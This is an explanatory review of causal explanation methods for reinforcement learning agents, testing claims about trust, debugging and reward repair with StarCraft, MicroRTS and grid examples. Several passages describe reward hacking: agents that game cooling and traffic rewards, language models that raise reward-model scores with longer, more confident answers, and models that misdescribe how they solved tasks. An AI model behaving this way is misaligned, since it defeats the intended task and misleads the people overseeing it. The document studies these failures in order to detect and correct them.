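# Do causal explanations of reinforcement learning agents build trust and help correct reward functions?

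## What is claimed for causal explanations

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring what happens. A causal explanation of the agent answers questions like "why did it do that?" using a causal model, which is a graph of which variables affect which, with equations for how much. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) presents an early method for agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II, and others have since built on it. Supporters expect four benefits: people would trust agents more, developers would find faults sooner, designers would write better reward functions, and agents would exploit badly written ones less often. An experiment that supports one of these claims may have no bearing on the other three.

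### An agent and its reward function

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a small test world called Treasure Grid, which will do to fix the vocabulary. It has six squares by six, with large treasures worth 10 points, small treasures worth 1 and pits that cost 5. The state is the situation the agent faces at a given moment, here its own position and the layout of treasures and pits. An action is a move to a neighbouring square. After every action the reward function gives the agent a number. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected discounted return:

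return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A small treasure reached on the first move is worth 1, while a large treasure reached on the sixth move is worth 10γ⁵, which is about 9.5 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.02 when γ is 0.3. The same grid and points can therefore produce opposite policies depending on γ, which people watching the agent can't see.

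With thirty-six squares and fixed treasures, a person could print the whole policy as a table and read it. This is impossible for larger problems. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) notes that designers then approximate the policy with a neural network, which uses many numerical weights to turn an observation into an action. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) points to two further obstacles: the total score gives little insight into behaviour, and it is hard to tell which of an agent's many actions produced the outcome.

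Watching the agent does not always reveal the fault either. If a trained agent stays near the small treasures and never sets out for a large one, at least four of the faults that Rachum and colleagues plan to plant in their agents could be responsible. The discount factor may be 0.3. The training routine may clip rewards, so that the agent receives the same reward for 10 points as for 1. Somebody may have set the large treasure's value at 1.5 instead of 10. Or the designer may have added a penalty for every step, perhaps to hurry the agent along, which makes long walks unattractive. The wrong treasure value and the step penalty are examples of reward misspecification, in which maximising the reward function does not produce the behaviour the designer wanted. When an agent exploits such a gap to earn high reward without doing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking. Each of the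 four faults needs a different repair, so a developer would want an explanation that distinguishes them.

### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

Changing a cause changes the outcome, whereas a correlation is a pattern in what an observer sees. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment mainly to patients they sense are gravely ill.

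A made-up example shows how badly the records can then mislead. Suppose half of all patients are gravely ill. Treatment raises survival from 20 to 40 per cent among them, and from 80 to 90 per cent among the other patients. Doctors treat nine in ten of the gravely ill and one in ten of the others. In the records, 45 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 74 per cent of untreated ones, so the treatment appears to lower survival. Yet 65 per cent of all patients would survive if doctors treated everyone, compared with 50 per cent if they treated no one.

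Setting a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it, is an intervention, and the notation do(a) marks it. Write R for the outcome, s for what is on the patient's record, a for the treatment and u for the hidden severity. The two averages then differ in a single factor:

E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

The upper line weights each level of severity by how common it is among patients who received the treatment, while the lower line uses how common it is among all patients with that record.

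Agents can make the same mistake. In a hypothetical case from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, a self-driving car trained in sunny California learns that a blue sky means it is safe to accelerate, and fails in overcast Seattle. This mistake is called causal confusion, which means relying on a feature that accompanied success in training but did not cause it. Researchers have a great advantage over doctors because they can intervene on an agent as often as they like. Kekić and colleagues, for example, add small random shifts to a trained agent's actions and record how the total reward changes.

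A counterfactual concerns a single past case, such as whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it. To answer, one infers the hidden circumstances from what happened, changes the one action, and works out the result with those circumstances held fixed. That takes a structural causal model, a set of variables with one equation for each, describing how its causes produce its value. In writing about agents, "counterfactual" has two senses that are easy to confuse. It can mean what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise or, as in the definition Saulières gives, which part of the state would have to change for the agent to choose otherwise. The first sense is about the world and the second is about the agent's policy, so someone could answer one kind of question correctly and still get the other wrong.

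The case for causal explanations comes largely from Miller (2018), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which surveys over 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences. Miller concludes that people usually ask why an event happened instead of another they had in mind. They expect one or two causes selected from many, find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless a cause explains them, and treat explaining as a conversation, adapted to what the listener already believes. In one experiment he reports, Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they judged whether a collision between two balls had caused one of them to pass through a gate. Participants looked along the path that ball would have taken without the collision. Miller also ranks questions by the reasoning they need: "what" questions need association, "how" questions intervention, and "why" questions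 counterfactuals.

He also co-wrote the StarCraft paper, and its explanations closely follow his findings. When a user asks why the agent built supply depots and not barracks, the method of Madumal and colleagues produces the answer that more supply depots are desirable because the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. This answer contrasts two actions and omits most of the causal chain.

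Miller's review is about how people explain everyday events to one another. It gives good reason to expect that people will find causal, contrastive answers natural, but it does not show that such answers are true of a neural network. It also finds that people want one or two causes out of many, so a short answer may satisfy a user but omit the cause a developer needs.

### The four claims and the test each requires

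Da Costa Cunha and colleagues make the most definite claim about trust. They write that causal explanations "faithfully reflect agent reasoning, improving user trust and understanding", because the explanations derive from the decision-making model itself. However, the explanation algorithm in their survey learns how the environment moves from one state to the next, and Madumal and colleagues likewise describe their model as an approximation of the environment's causal structure relative to the agent's actions. An explanation from such a model could correctly describe what supply depots do for an army even if the agent built the depot for some other reason. Faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what actually produces the behaviour, therefore needs to be tested separately.

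Even if the explanations are faithful, raising trust is not always desirable, because some agents are unreliable. The better goal is calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on an agent more or less according to how reliable it is. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as teaching people "when to trust autonomous agents and when to contest their decisions". A questionnaire on how much people trust the agent cannot measure this. An experiment would need an agent that is sometimes wrong, participants who may accept or overrule each decision, and a comparison group without the explanation. If the agent is right seven times in ten, participants who trust it fully and accept every decision will be right seven times, while those who overrule only the three bad decisions will be right all ten times and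 might well report lower trust.

The most common claims are about debugging. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) motivate their method by the opacity of trained agents, which they describe as "diminishing trust and complicating efforts to debug and improve agent behavior". Kekić and colleagues claim that their approach can uncover biases and failure modes in trained policies. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asserts that effective explanations "can significantly enhance trust and debugging efficiency", but it covers many kinds of explanation, so applying its conclusion to causal ones requires further evidence. Support for the debugging claim would come from an experiment in which developers look for a fault they did not plant, and those with the explanation identify it more often or sooner than those with the same time and access but no explanation.

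Researchers often ask people whether an explanation was complete or satisfying, which is easier to measure. Gyevnar and Towers object that such ratings show only users' opinions. They list five measures of how well people can use an explanation: whether they can predict the agent's next action, its overall goal or its next sub-goal, whether they can say what change in the state would make it act differently, and how long they take to answer. These measures are an improvement, but each has limits. Next actions may be easy to guess, and a correct guess reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of steps. People can also predict what an agent will do without being able to diagnose its fault. Anyone who has watched the treasure agent for a minute can predict that it will stay near the small treasures, without being any closer to knowing which of the four faults it has.

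An explanation that helps a developer find a fault may not help them repair it. Rachum and colleagues use repair as their standard, writing that "to understand a mechanism is to be able to fix it when it breaks". In their planned experiment, which has no results yet, a language model that writes code receives a broken agent and an explanation method, queries the method as often as its budget allows, and submits a repair. The score is how well the repaired agent performs compared with agents repaired without any explanation method. It deliberately ignores whether the model can name the cause, so a lucky rewrite could score well without a diagnosis. Conversely, one planned fault is a data-centre cooling agent that trained on summer weather and now runs in winter, which a developer might spot at once and still have no quick way to fix.

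The claim about reward functions is vaguer. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning towards the intended task. The causal chain from action to reward is supposed to show the designer what the agent is in effect pursuing, so that the designer can change the reward accordingly. The published statements tend not to go that far. Kekić and colleagues say that identifying failure modes can guide more efficient training and improve policy architectures or learning algorithms, and Zhang and colleagues speak of improving agent behaviour. Explanations could plausibly improve reward functions too, but that is a further claim. To test it, designers would revise a faulty reward function with or without the explanation, retrain the agent, and score it on a separate measure of the intended task. The measure must be separate because a designer could raise the agent's score on the revised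 reward simply by increasing the rewards.

The most ambitious of the four claims is that explanations reduce reward hacking. The planned benchmark includes two more faults of this kind. A cooling agent swings its temperature settings back and forth, which keeps momentary energy use low but breaks the longer-term heat limits. A traffic-light agent switches phases rapidly, which inflates the number of cars passing per second while the queues grow. In both cases the reward rises as the real goal suffers, so an experiment has to measure the two separately and show that explanations led someone to make a change that closed the gap. It should then continue training, because a corrective reward may replace one hack with another. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for language models, warns that each extra shaping term gives the policy something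 new to exploit.

Some of the strongest claims on this point come from work on related methods. *IR3* (2026) promises interpretable signals for auditing and mitigating reward hacking in language models. Its method reconstructs the reward function from pairs of responses, one from the trained model and one from a baseline, and then scores how much each feature contributes to the hacking. This may be useful, but the explanation does not come from an explicit causal model, so the method's success would not show that causal explanations work.

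### Three uses of causal models

Much of the research that combines causal methods with reinforcement learning doesn't produce explanations for anyone. A direct test of the four claims would check whether users or developers who receive an explanation and act on it do better than those who don't receive one. Rachum and colleagues used a language model in place of a developer, and they concede that what helps the model may not help a human.

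When a causal method is used inside training, it doesn't give a person an explanation to read. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) likewise treats causal methods in imitation and reinforcement learning as distinct from explanations produced after the fact. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) feeds causal signals to a language model as part of its reward, to discourage shortcuts. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) comes closer to explanation because it addresses models that solve a task correctly but misdescribe how they did it. However, the causal information still goes to the reward model that scores the answers, not to a person. The survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues includes a simpler case, an algorithm that hides from the policy every feature already labelled as spurious. Somebody has to know which features are spurious, and an explanation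 might supply that knowledge, but a good score for the resulting agent isn't evidence that it did.

Designers also use causal models to reason about a whole class of systems. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this for language models trained on human preferences. A reward model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the paper's causal diagram, an arrow runs from the answer to surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone, and another runs from those features to the predicted score. A language model can therefore raise its score by writing longer and more confident answers that people like no better. The diagram clearly shows how this reward hacking arises, and a designer could act on it without seeing an explanation of a particular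 agent's behaviour.

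## How a causal explanation of an action is computed

A diagram like that one covers a whole class of systems, but explaining why one agent took one action needs more detail, including how much a change in one variable changes the next. Madumal and colleagues start from the structural causal model, as the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl formalised it, and add the agent's actions. Later methods keep much of this design, but some no longer need a person to draw the causal graph.

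### The formal definitions

A structural causal model is a pair:

M = (𝒮, F), with 𝒮 = (U, V, R)

U contains the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model. V contains the endogenous variables, whose values the model determines. R gives the values each variable can take (R is not the reward here). F contains one equation F_X for each endogenous variable X, which computes the value of X from other variables.

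*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same team, illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee. Rain is exogenous because the robot's actions don't affect it. Whether the user has coffee is endogenous, and its equation makes it true when the robot has coffee and is in the right place. A set of variables is an actual cause of an event if the event would not have happened in some alternative situation where those variables had different values. The robot having coffee and being in the right place are together the actual cause of the user having coffee. An explanation consists of the causes the listener doesn't already know.

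An action influence model adds the agent's set of actions, A, to the signature, which becomes (U, V, R, A). Each variable has a separate equation, written F_{X.A}, for each action that influences it. The StarCraft agent of Madumal and colleagues plays a simplified version of the game with four actions and nine variables. Its graph has the following arrows.

| Action | Arrows start at | Arrows end at |
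|---|---|---|
| Build supply depot | workers (W) | supply depots (S) |
| Build barracks | workers (W) | barracks (B) |
| Train offensive unit | supply depots (S), barracks (B) | number of own units (A_n) |
| Attack | number, health and location of own units, enemy location | destroyed units (D_u), destroyed buildings (D_b) |

The number of units therefore depends on depots and barracks only when the agent trains a unit. No arrows leave D_u or D_b, so they are by definition the reward variables. To explain a particular moment, the program sets every state variable to its current value in the game, so the exogenous variables no longer matter.

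### From a drawn graph to an explanation

A person first decides which variables affect which and draws these relationships as arrows. Madumal and colleagues argue that this is much easier than learning the workings of the game from scratch, and that the assumed directions can be tested against data.

The sizes of the effects come from the agent's own training. After each step the program stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws random batches from this store and fits regressions to them, updating only the equations that belong to the recorded action. A record of the agent building a depot, for instance, updates only the equation that predicts depots from workers. With linear regression, the equation for training a unit has the form

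A_n ≈ β₀ + β₁S + β₂B

and learning means finding the three β values. Decision trees and small neural networks can replace the linear formula. In each case the aim is an approximation good enough to explain single cases, which is less than a full simulator of the game.

The regression will fit a number to any arrow that a person draws. Depots and armies both grow as a game goes on, so β₁ could be positive even if depots did nothing for the army. In StarCraft the arrow is correct because the number of depots limits the number of units, but the person drawing the arrow had to know that beforehand.

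To explain an action, the program starts at the variable that the action changes directly, which is called the head node. A depth-first search then follows each path of arrows to its end before trying another, until it has reached all the reward variables. The complete explanation is a triple:

(X_r = x_r, X_h = x_h, X_i = x_i)

Here X_r stands for the reward variables, X_h for the head node and X_i for the variables between them, each with its current value. Long chains would overwhelm a user, so Madumal and colleagues define a minimally complete explanation. It keeps only the head node (the immediate reason), the reward variables, and the variables just before the rewards, which express the goal in terms a person can understand.

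For the supply depot, the chain runs from S to A_n to D_u and D_b, so the shortened version omits nothing. If the agent had a fifth action, training a worker, the chain would run from workers to depots and barracks, then to the army, and then to destroyed enemies. The shortened version would omit depots and barracks, so a user would learn that workers lead to an army but not how.

### Why a supply depot and not barracks?

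In the worked example, the agent has built a supply depot and a user asks why it did not build barracks. The program compares the actual state with a counterfactual one.

| Variable | Actual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Workers (W) | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots (S) | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks (B) | 2 | 2 |
| Own units (A_n) | 22 | 22 |
| Destroyed units (D_u) | 10 | 10 |
| Destroyed buildings (D_b) | 7 | 7 |

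It then extracts the chain for each action. The depot chain is S → A_n → [D_u, D_b] and the barracks chain is B → A_n → [D_u, D_b]. Following Miller's finding that people want to hear what differs between the two cases, the program discards whatever has the same value in both and keeps the contrast, together with the rewards of the actual action:

([S = 1], [S = 3], [D_u = 10, D_b = 7])

A template turns this into the sentence described earlier, in which building a depot is "more desirable" because it increases the number of supply depots and serves the goal of destroying the enemy. The sentence leaves out the numbers, so a user learns that more depots were desirable, but not that the agent had one or that three would have been enough.

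It is also hard to see how the formal definition produces the value of 3 for S. Under the definition, the program keeps the variables that lead into the alternative action at their current values and uses the equations to simulate the variables that come after it. Building barracks comes before B, A_n and the rewards, but not S. Applied literally, the definition would leave S at 1 and change B, whereas in the example B stays at 2 and S rises to 3.

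The example better fits Madumal and colleagues' informal description of the counterfactual as the best conditions for choosing the other action. On that reading, an agent that already had three depots would have built barracks. The equations do not show this, because they describe the game and not the agent's policy. They also do not show that the depot was "more desirable", since the numbers of destroyed units and buildings are the same in both columns.

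### Adding the action that comes later

A depot helps destroy the enemy only if the agent later trains units and attacks, and the sentence mentions neither step. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* aims to supply what is missing. It also acknowledges a more basic problem with the earlier equations, which explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it.

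The new method borrows the opportunity chain from psychology, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm makes it possible for someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. In 240 explanations that people wrote of StarCraft agents, future actions were the third most common element. The method therefore adds a "distal action", the later action that depends most on the present one.

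To get at the agent's reasons, the method trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree learns from stored pairs of states and actions, and the researchers allow it only as many end points as there are actions, so that its reasons stay short. In StarCraft, the published thresholds amount to four rules:

- with five or fewer units and two or fewer barracks, build barracks;
- with five or fewer units and more than two barracks, build a supply depot;
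- with six to eighteen units, train a marine;
- with more than eighteen units, attack.

A "why" explanation starts with the variables that the tree tested to reach the action. For building a supply depot, these are the number of units and the number of barracks. The program then removes every variable not on the action's causal chain in the hand-drawn graph. Barracks are not on the chain from depots to rewards, so the explanation gives only the number of units and the goal.

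This filter can remove the decisive reason. In the tree, the number of barracks separates building a depot from building barracks. Although that number is irrelevant to what a depot does in the game, it is highly relevant to why the imitated agent built one. Combining a model of the policy with a model of the environment therefore doesn't guarantee an explanation of the choice.

"Why not" questions use a separate algorithm, which *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists step by step:

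1. Find the thresholds that led the tree to the actual action.
2. Move the state just past one of them, by a small amount such as 0.01.
3. Ask the tree which action it now predicts, and collect the variables it tested.
4. Repeat for each of the other thresholds.
5. Keep the variables that are also on the causal chain of the alternative action, and contrast their actual and changed values.

Suppose the agent has three barracks and builds a depot. Lowering the number of barracks to 1.99 makes the tree predict building a barracks instead, so the explanation contrasts 3 with 1.99, which in practice means two or fewer. This counterfactual clearly concerns the agent's choice, or at least the tree's version of it. As listed, however, the algorithm would not easily explain why an agent with four units did not attack, because raising the count just past five leads to training a marine, and an attack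 needs more than eighteen units.

A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, predicts the distal action from the preceding states and actions. It has a hidden layer of 10 units. It is trained to predict the next action on the causal chain, and it also predicts the expected total reward. Predicting what usually comes next does not show that the current action made it possible, so the program mentions the predicted action only if it is on the current action's chain in the hand-drawn graph.

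In the published example, an agent with ten units trains a marine, and a user asks why it did not build barracks. Under the earlier method, the answer would be that the agent wants more units to destroy the enemy. The distal version adds that the number of units is "less than the optimal number 18" and that training a marine enables an attack. This is more informative, but 18 is the point at which the tree switches from training to attacking, so it explains why the agent isn't attacking yet. The user's question about barracks depends on a different threshold, five, which the accompanying text does give as the counterfactual value.

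### Learning the arrows with independence tests

Both methods need a hand-drawn graph and a finite list of actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) removes both requirements. People still divide the state and the action into named variables. They may also name outcome variables, such as whether a spacecraft has crashed, and they define the reward as a sum of parts.

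Learning a separate graph for each action would split the data into small portions, and it would be impossible for an engine throttle that can take any value between −1 and 1. Yu and colleagues therefore learn a single graph in which actions are variables like any others. Its inputs are the current state and action, and its outputs are the next state and the outcomes. They assume that the outputs arise independently of one another once the inputs are fixed. Every arrow then runs from an input to an output, so its direction is never in doubt, and only its existence remains to be tested:

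uᵢ → vⱼ exactly when uᵢ and vⱼ are still statistically dependent, given all the other inputs

To test for an arrow from depots to barracks, for example, the program in effect compares moments when the number of depots differs but the other variables, such as workers, money, time and action, are the same. If the next number of barracks still varies with the number of depots, the program draws the arrow. This is a conditional independence test, and it separates many real influences from correlations. It can still go wrong if the list of variables leaves out one that affects both the supposed cause and its effect.

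Neural networks then learn the equations. For each output, the network gives every input variable an influence weight that depends on the action:

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σₘ exp(kₘ · q))

The vector q summarises the action, and each state variable i has its own learned vector kᵢ. The sum covers all the state variables with an arrow to that output, and the 1 in the denominator leaves a share of the weight for the action itself. The network then combines the variables' contributions in proportion to their weights and predicts a probability distribution for the output.

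In an invented example, the next number of marines has two parents, barracks and game time, and the action is to build a marine. If the products kᵢ · q are 2 for barracks and −1 for game time, the weights are about 0.84 for barracks, 0.04 for game time and 0.11 for the action. The researchers remove arrows whose weights are below a threshold they set, so a threshold of 0.1 would remove the arrow from game time. A different action gives a different q and may leave a different set of arrows, which turns the single graph back into an action influence model.

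The weights describe how much the network uses a variable when predicting, not how much the outcome would change if someone altered that variable.

To explain an action, the program uses the learned model and the agent's policy to simulate the most likely states and actions over the next several steps, or takes the recorded sequence if there is one. It connects the variables of successive steps with the arrows that hold for each step's action. At the first step it includes only outputs that the action affects, so the chain shows only the consequences of that action. A search then highlights every path to the rewards the user cares about. Unlike the 2020 search, this procedure checks what the agent would do next, so it would not explain building a depot as a step towards an army that this agent never trains.

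Yu and colleagues demonstrate the method on a StarCraft mini-game in which the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible and earns one point for each. The resulting causal chain gives two reasons for building a supply depot: the agent needs one before it can build barracks, and the number of depots limits the number of marines. This explanation is more useful than saying that the agent built a depot to have more depots, and nobody had to specify the causal links by hand.

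The graph also lacks an arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, which any player would expect because more workers collect more minerals and bring in more income. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent exploring too little with additional workers. A missing arrow may therefore mean either that there is no effect or that the agent never collected the data that would reveal one. A developer who knows the game could take this one as a hint about the agent's training, but a newcomer might conclude that workers don't affect income.

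The same ambiguity appears in the paper's other demonstration, a simulated lunar lander. The chain correctly runs from the engines to the craft's velocities, then to its angle and its distance from the target, but no variable has an arrow to the outcome of coming to rest. The paper attributes this to a lack of opportunities in the data, but also concludes that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the agent's policy. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the lack of data alone would explain the missing arrow.

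Yu and colleagues also use their model to train agents, and argue that an explanation is more faithful to an agent's intention when it comes from the model that trained the agent. This applies to the StarCraft agent, which learned partly from the model's simulations, but not to the lander, for which they fitted the model to 150,000 samples from a finished policy. Even the StarCraft agent chooses its actions with a separate neural network, without using the graph.

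### Estimating treatment effects with regression trees

In CausalXRL, Zhang and colleagues also learn the graph from data, but their arrows are not tied to specific actions. They work with MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game in which each player controls many units at once. Each type of unit can do only certain things, so an arrow from attacking units to the enemy base would appear whenever the units attack it, which a spectator could already see. They look instead for relations between strategic quantities, such as whether more barracks lead to more ranged units.

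They treat each possible arrow as a question about a treatment, much as a medical researcher would. One variable is the treatment, another is the outcome, and all the rest are background conditions. For each pair, the program carries out these steps:

1. Put the numerical variables on a common scale, on which 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
2. Fit a model that predicts the next change in the outcome from the treatment and the background conditions.
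3. Predict that change with the treatment set to 1 and again with it set to 0, leaving the background x as it was, and take the difference, τ = f(1, x) − f(0, x).
4. Collect these estimates and draw the arrow if the 2.5th percentile is above zero or the 97.5th percentile is below it.

The model in the second step adds up the predictions of many small regression trees, a technique called Bayesian additive regression trees. The program would draw an arrow if the middle 95 per cent of the estimates for barracks and ranged units ran from 0.1 to 0.8, but not if they ran from −0.1 to 0.8, because that range includes zero. Zhang and colleagues describe the rule as conservative because it is meant to avoid false arrows. However, it can miss a real effect that is positive in some situations and negative in others. They suggest grouping similar situations first and keeping an arrow if any group shows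 a consistent effect.

They also present the method as faster than independence tests. The number of tests can grow as n^(k+2) for n variables with up to k neighbours each, compared with n² for their own procedure. The n^(k+2) figure applies to general search algorithms, which test each pair of variables against many subsets of the others. Yu and colleagues need only one test for each pair of input and output, or 42 tests for the seven inputs and six outputs of their StarCraft game. The comparison is therefore less relevant to their method than it seems, although a single test can still be slow.

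The program produces a global graph from all recorded games and a local graph for any single moment, in which each arrow shows the average estimated effect. In one example, a blue worker is building barracks while the red side produces a heavy unit. The local graph links blue barracks to blue ranged units, and those units to fewer red heavy units. A few steps later, a ranged unit from the new barracks destroys a red heavy unit, which agrees with the graph but is only one case.

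The graphs can also contain loops. In the same example, blue heavy units and blue ranged units each reduce the number of the other, with effects of −0.88 and −0.55, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a trade-off in production. Readers can't follow the arrows to a reward, as they can in an action influence model, because a loop has no end point and the reward isn't among the MicroRTS variables, which are counts of units and buildings.

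Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour in the recorded games, and say that the graphs do not recover the agent's internal reasoning. This is much more modest than da Costa Cunha and colleagues' claim of faithfulness.

### What people still have to supply

Automating the arrows leaves a good deal of human work in place.

| Method | Variables | Arrows | Other human choices |
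|---|---|---|---|
| Action influence model | A person selects them | A person draws them | Type of regression, sentence template |
| Distal explanation model | A person selects them | A person draws them | Size of the decision tree, sentence template |
| Causal world model | A person selects them | Independence tests | Thresholds for arrows and weights, division of the reward |
| CausalXRL | Experts nominate them | Estimated treatment effects | Values that count as treated and untreated |

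The choice of variables matters most. The StarCraft interface provides hundreds, too many for the independence tests, so Yu and colleagues reduce them to six and leave details such as the placement of barracks to simple fixed rules. A MicroRTS map has 16 × 16 squares with 27 features each, or 6,912 numbers, which Zhang and colleagues replace with counts of each type of unit. Programs can propose variables, but Zhang and colleagues note that people must still group, prune and align them before users can understand them.

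The choice of variables also affects whether the arrows are correct. Zhang and colleagues assume that their list contains every relevant variable, because a hidden one could produce a false effect. They therefore add elapsed time, since things that tend to happen at the same stage of a game can look like cause and effect. But unit counts omit the units' positions, which plausibly affect both what a player builds and which units survive.

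Some causes of behaviour are missing from all of these lists because they are part of the training, not the game. The treasure-hunting agent might stay near small treasures because its designer set the large treasure's value at 1.5 instead of 10. A causal model that included the reward could reveal this mistake through the size of an arrow. But if the cause were a discount factor of 0.3, the moves, treasures and points would all work as they should, and an accurate model of the environment would look the same as it does for a properly trained agent. Simulating the policy, as Yu and colleagues do, would show the agent heading for the small treasures, which the developer already knew.

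## Computer tests of accuracy and faithfulness

A causal model can produce fluent explanations even when it is wrong, so researchers need a way to check it. In the cheapest check, which needs no human participants, a program uses the causal model to predict the agent's next action, and researchers count how often the prediction is correct. Madumal and colleagues ran this test, known as task prediction, because they assumed that a model too inaccurate to predict the agent's behaviour would be no use to a person either.

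### Forecasting the next action

Their program makes each forecast in four steps:

1. Put the current values of the variables into every equation.
2. Use each equation to predict the next value of its variable.
3. Measure the gap between that prediction and the variable's current value.
4. Forecast the action that belongs to the equation with the largest gap.

Suppose a StarCraft agent has one supply depot, two barracks and 22 units, and can build a depot, build barracks or train units (this example ignores attacks). If the equations predict that these actions would result in two depots, three barracks and 25 units, respectively, the gaps from the current numbers are 1, 1 and 3. The program forecasts that the agent will train units, the action with the largest gap.

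The rule assumes that the agent tries to follow the best possible policy and that the best action is the one with the biggest effect. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation. It fails whenever a small change matters more than a large one, for example when one more barracks would let the agent build a much bigger army later. The gaps are also hard to compare when the variables have different units. In a lunar landing simulation, the program has to compare a change in the craft's angle with a change in its speed, and the published procedure doesn't put them on a common scale.

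In 2020, the forecasts were correct 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft II when the equations used linear regression, but only about 57 per cent of the time in BipedalWalker. BipedalWalker simulates a two-legged robot, and the method could not properly handle its continuous movements. Accuracy on four other tasks fell in between. Madumal and colleagues concluded that the model performed reasonably well, and best where the causal structure was clear.

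These percentages mean little without a baseline. Random guessing would be right half the time in a task with two actions and a quarter of the time in a task with four. Always predicting the agent's most common action often does much better. If a StarCraft agent chose to train units in 19 of every 20 decisions, a program that always predicted training would score 95 per cent without any causal knowledge. The 2020 paper doesn't report the score for either baseline.

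*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, by the same team, provides a more demanding baseline: a small decision tree that learns to imitate the agent directly from its past choices. The table compares the tree's accuracy with the best result that any of three types of regression achieved for the causal equations.

| Task | Number of actions | Causal equations (%) | Small decision tree (%) |
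|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 2 | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| MountainCar (drive up a steep hill) | 3 | 69.7 | 88.7 |
| Taxi (collect and deliver a passenger) | 6 | 74.2 | 82.4 |
| LunarLander | 4 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| BipedalWalker | 4, continuous | 56.9 | 68.0 |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7 | 97.4 |

The tree predicted the agent's moves more accurately than the causal equations on all six tasks, though barely so in LunarLander. CartPole has only two actions, so the tree had only two end points and could make just one yes-or-no test of one variable. It was still about 11 percentage points more accurate than the equations. More tests didn't always help, since a tree of unlimited size scored only 86.0 per cent in StarCraft.

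The tree has an advantage over the 2020 rule because it was trained on the agent's choices, while the rule uses only equations about the game. Two treasure-hunting agents that differ only in their discount factor could have the same equations and still move in opposite directions from the same square. The rule would then make the same forecast for both and be wrong about at least one.

The distal method's forecasts come entirely from the tree, because the causal graph only filters the explanation afterwards. The improvement on the 2020 figures is therefore evidence for adding a model of the policy, but it does not test whether the causal part is correct.

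### CausalXRL against a decision tree

Zhang and colleagues tested CausalXRL against both a linear model and a decision tree from the start. These two baselines forecast the agent's action from the state features without a graph. In these tests, CausalXRL treats the action as one more variable in its graph and looks for the action's causes. For each variable with an arrow to the action, a separate model forecasts the action. The program then combines the forecasts, giving more weight to those from stronger arrows.

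| Task | Linear model (%) | Decision tree (%) | CausalXRL (%) | CausalXRL's lead over the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 | −2.7 |
| LunarLander | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 | +3.6 |
| PongDuel | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 | +1.9 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 | +5.7 |

Zhang and colleagues say the gains are substantially larger in complex environments such as PongDuel and MicroRTS. The MicroRTS-Lite result fits this claim, but the lead in PongDuel is smaller than in LunarLander, which they count as relatively simple. They also report F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms for each action. The F1 lead over the tree is 1.9 points in LunarLander, 2.3 in PongDuel and 3.7 in MicroRTS-Lite.

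The results have no error bars, which matters for margins this small. With 1,000 independent test moments, two equally accurate methods could easily differ by one or two points by chance. A larger test set would reduce that risk, but retraining the agents might still change the ranking.

Even if the margins are real, the graph may not explain them. Each of CausalXRL's forecasting models adds up many small regression trees, whereas the baseline is a single tree. Sums of trees usually predict better than one tree, so much of the lead might remain if the same technique used all the state features and no graph. The forecasting models also receive variables that the graph does not identify as causes of the action, so the score cannot show whether the causes alone contain enough information, which is the first of Zhang and colleagues' two criteria for a faithful model. Their second criterion is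 that the strength of an arrow should reflect how much the variable contributes to the forecast. A direct test of both criteria would keep the forecasting technique fixed and replace the learned arrows with random ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested only moments when the graph contained a cause for the action, so the score does not cover moments when the method had no explanation. They also left out action influence models, reasoning that those models aim to explain something different, so the study provides no direct comparison with them. CausalXRL's 88.7 per cent in LunarLander is not comparable with the 72.1 per cent from 2020, because the agents and the test cases were different.

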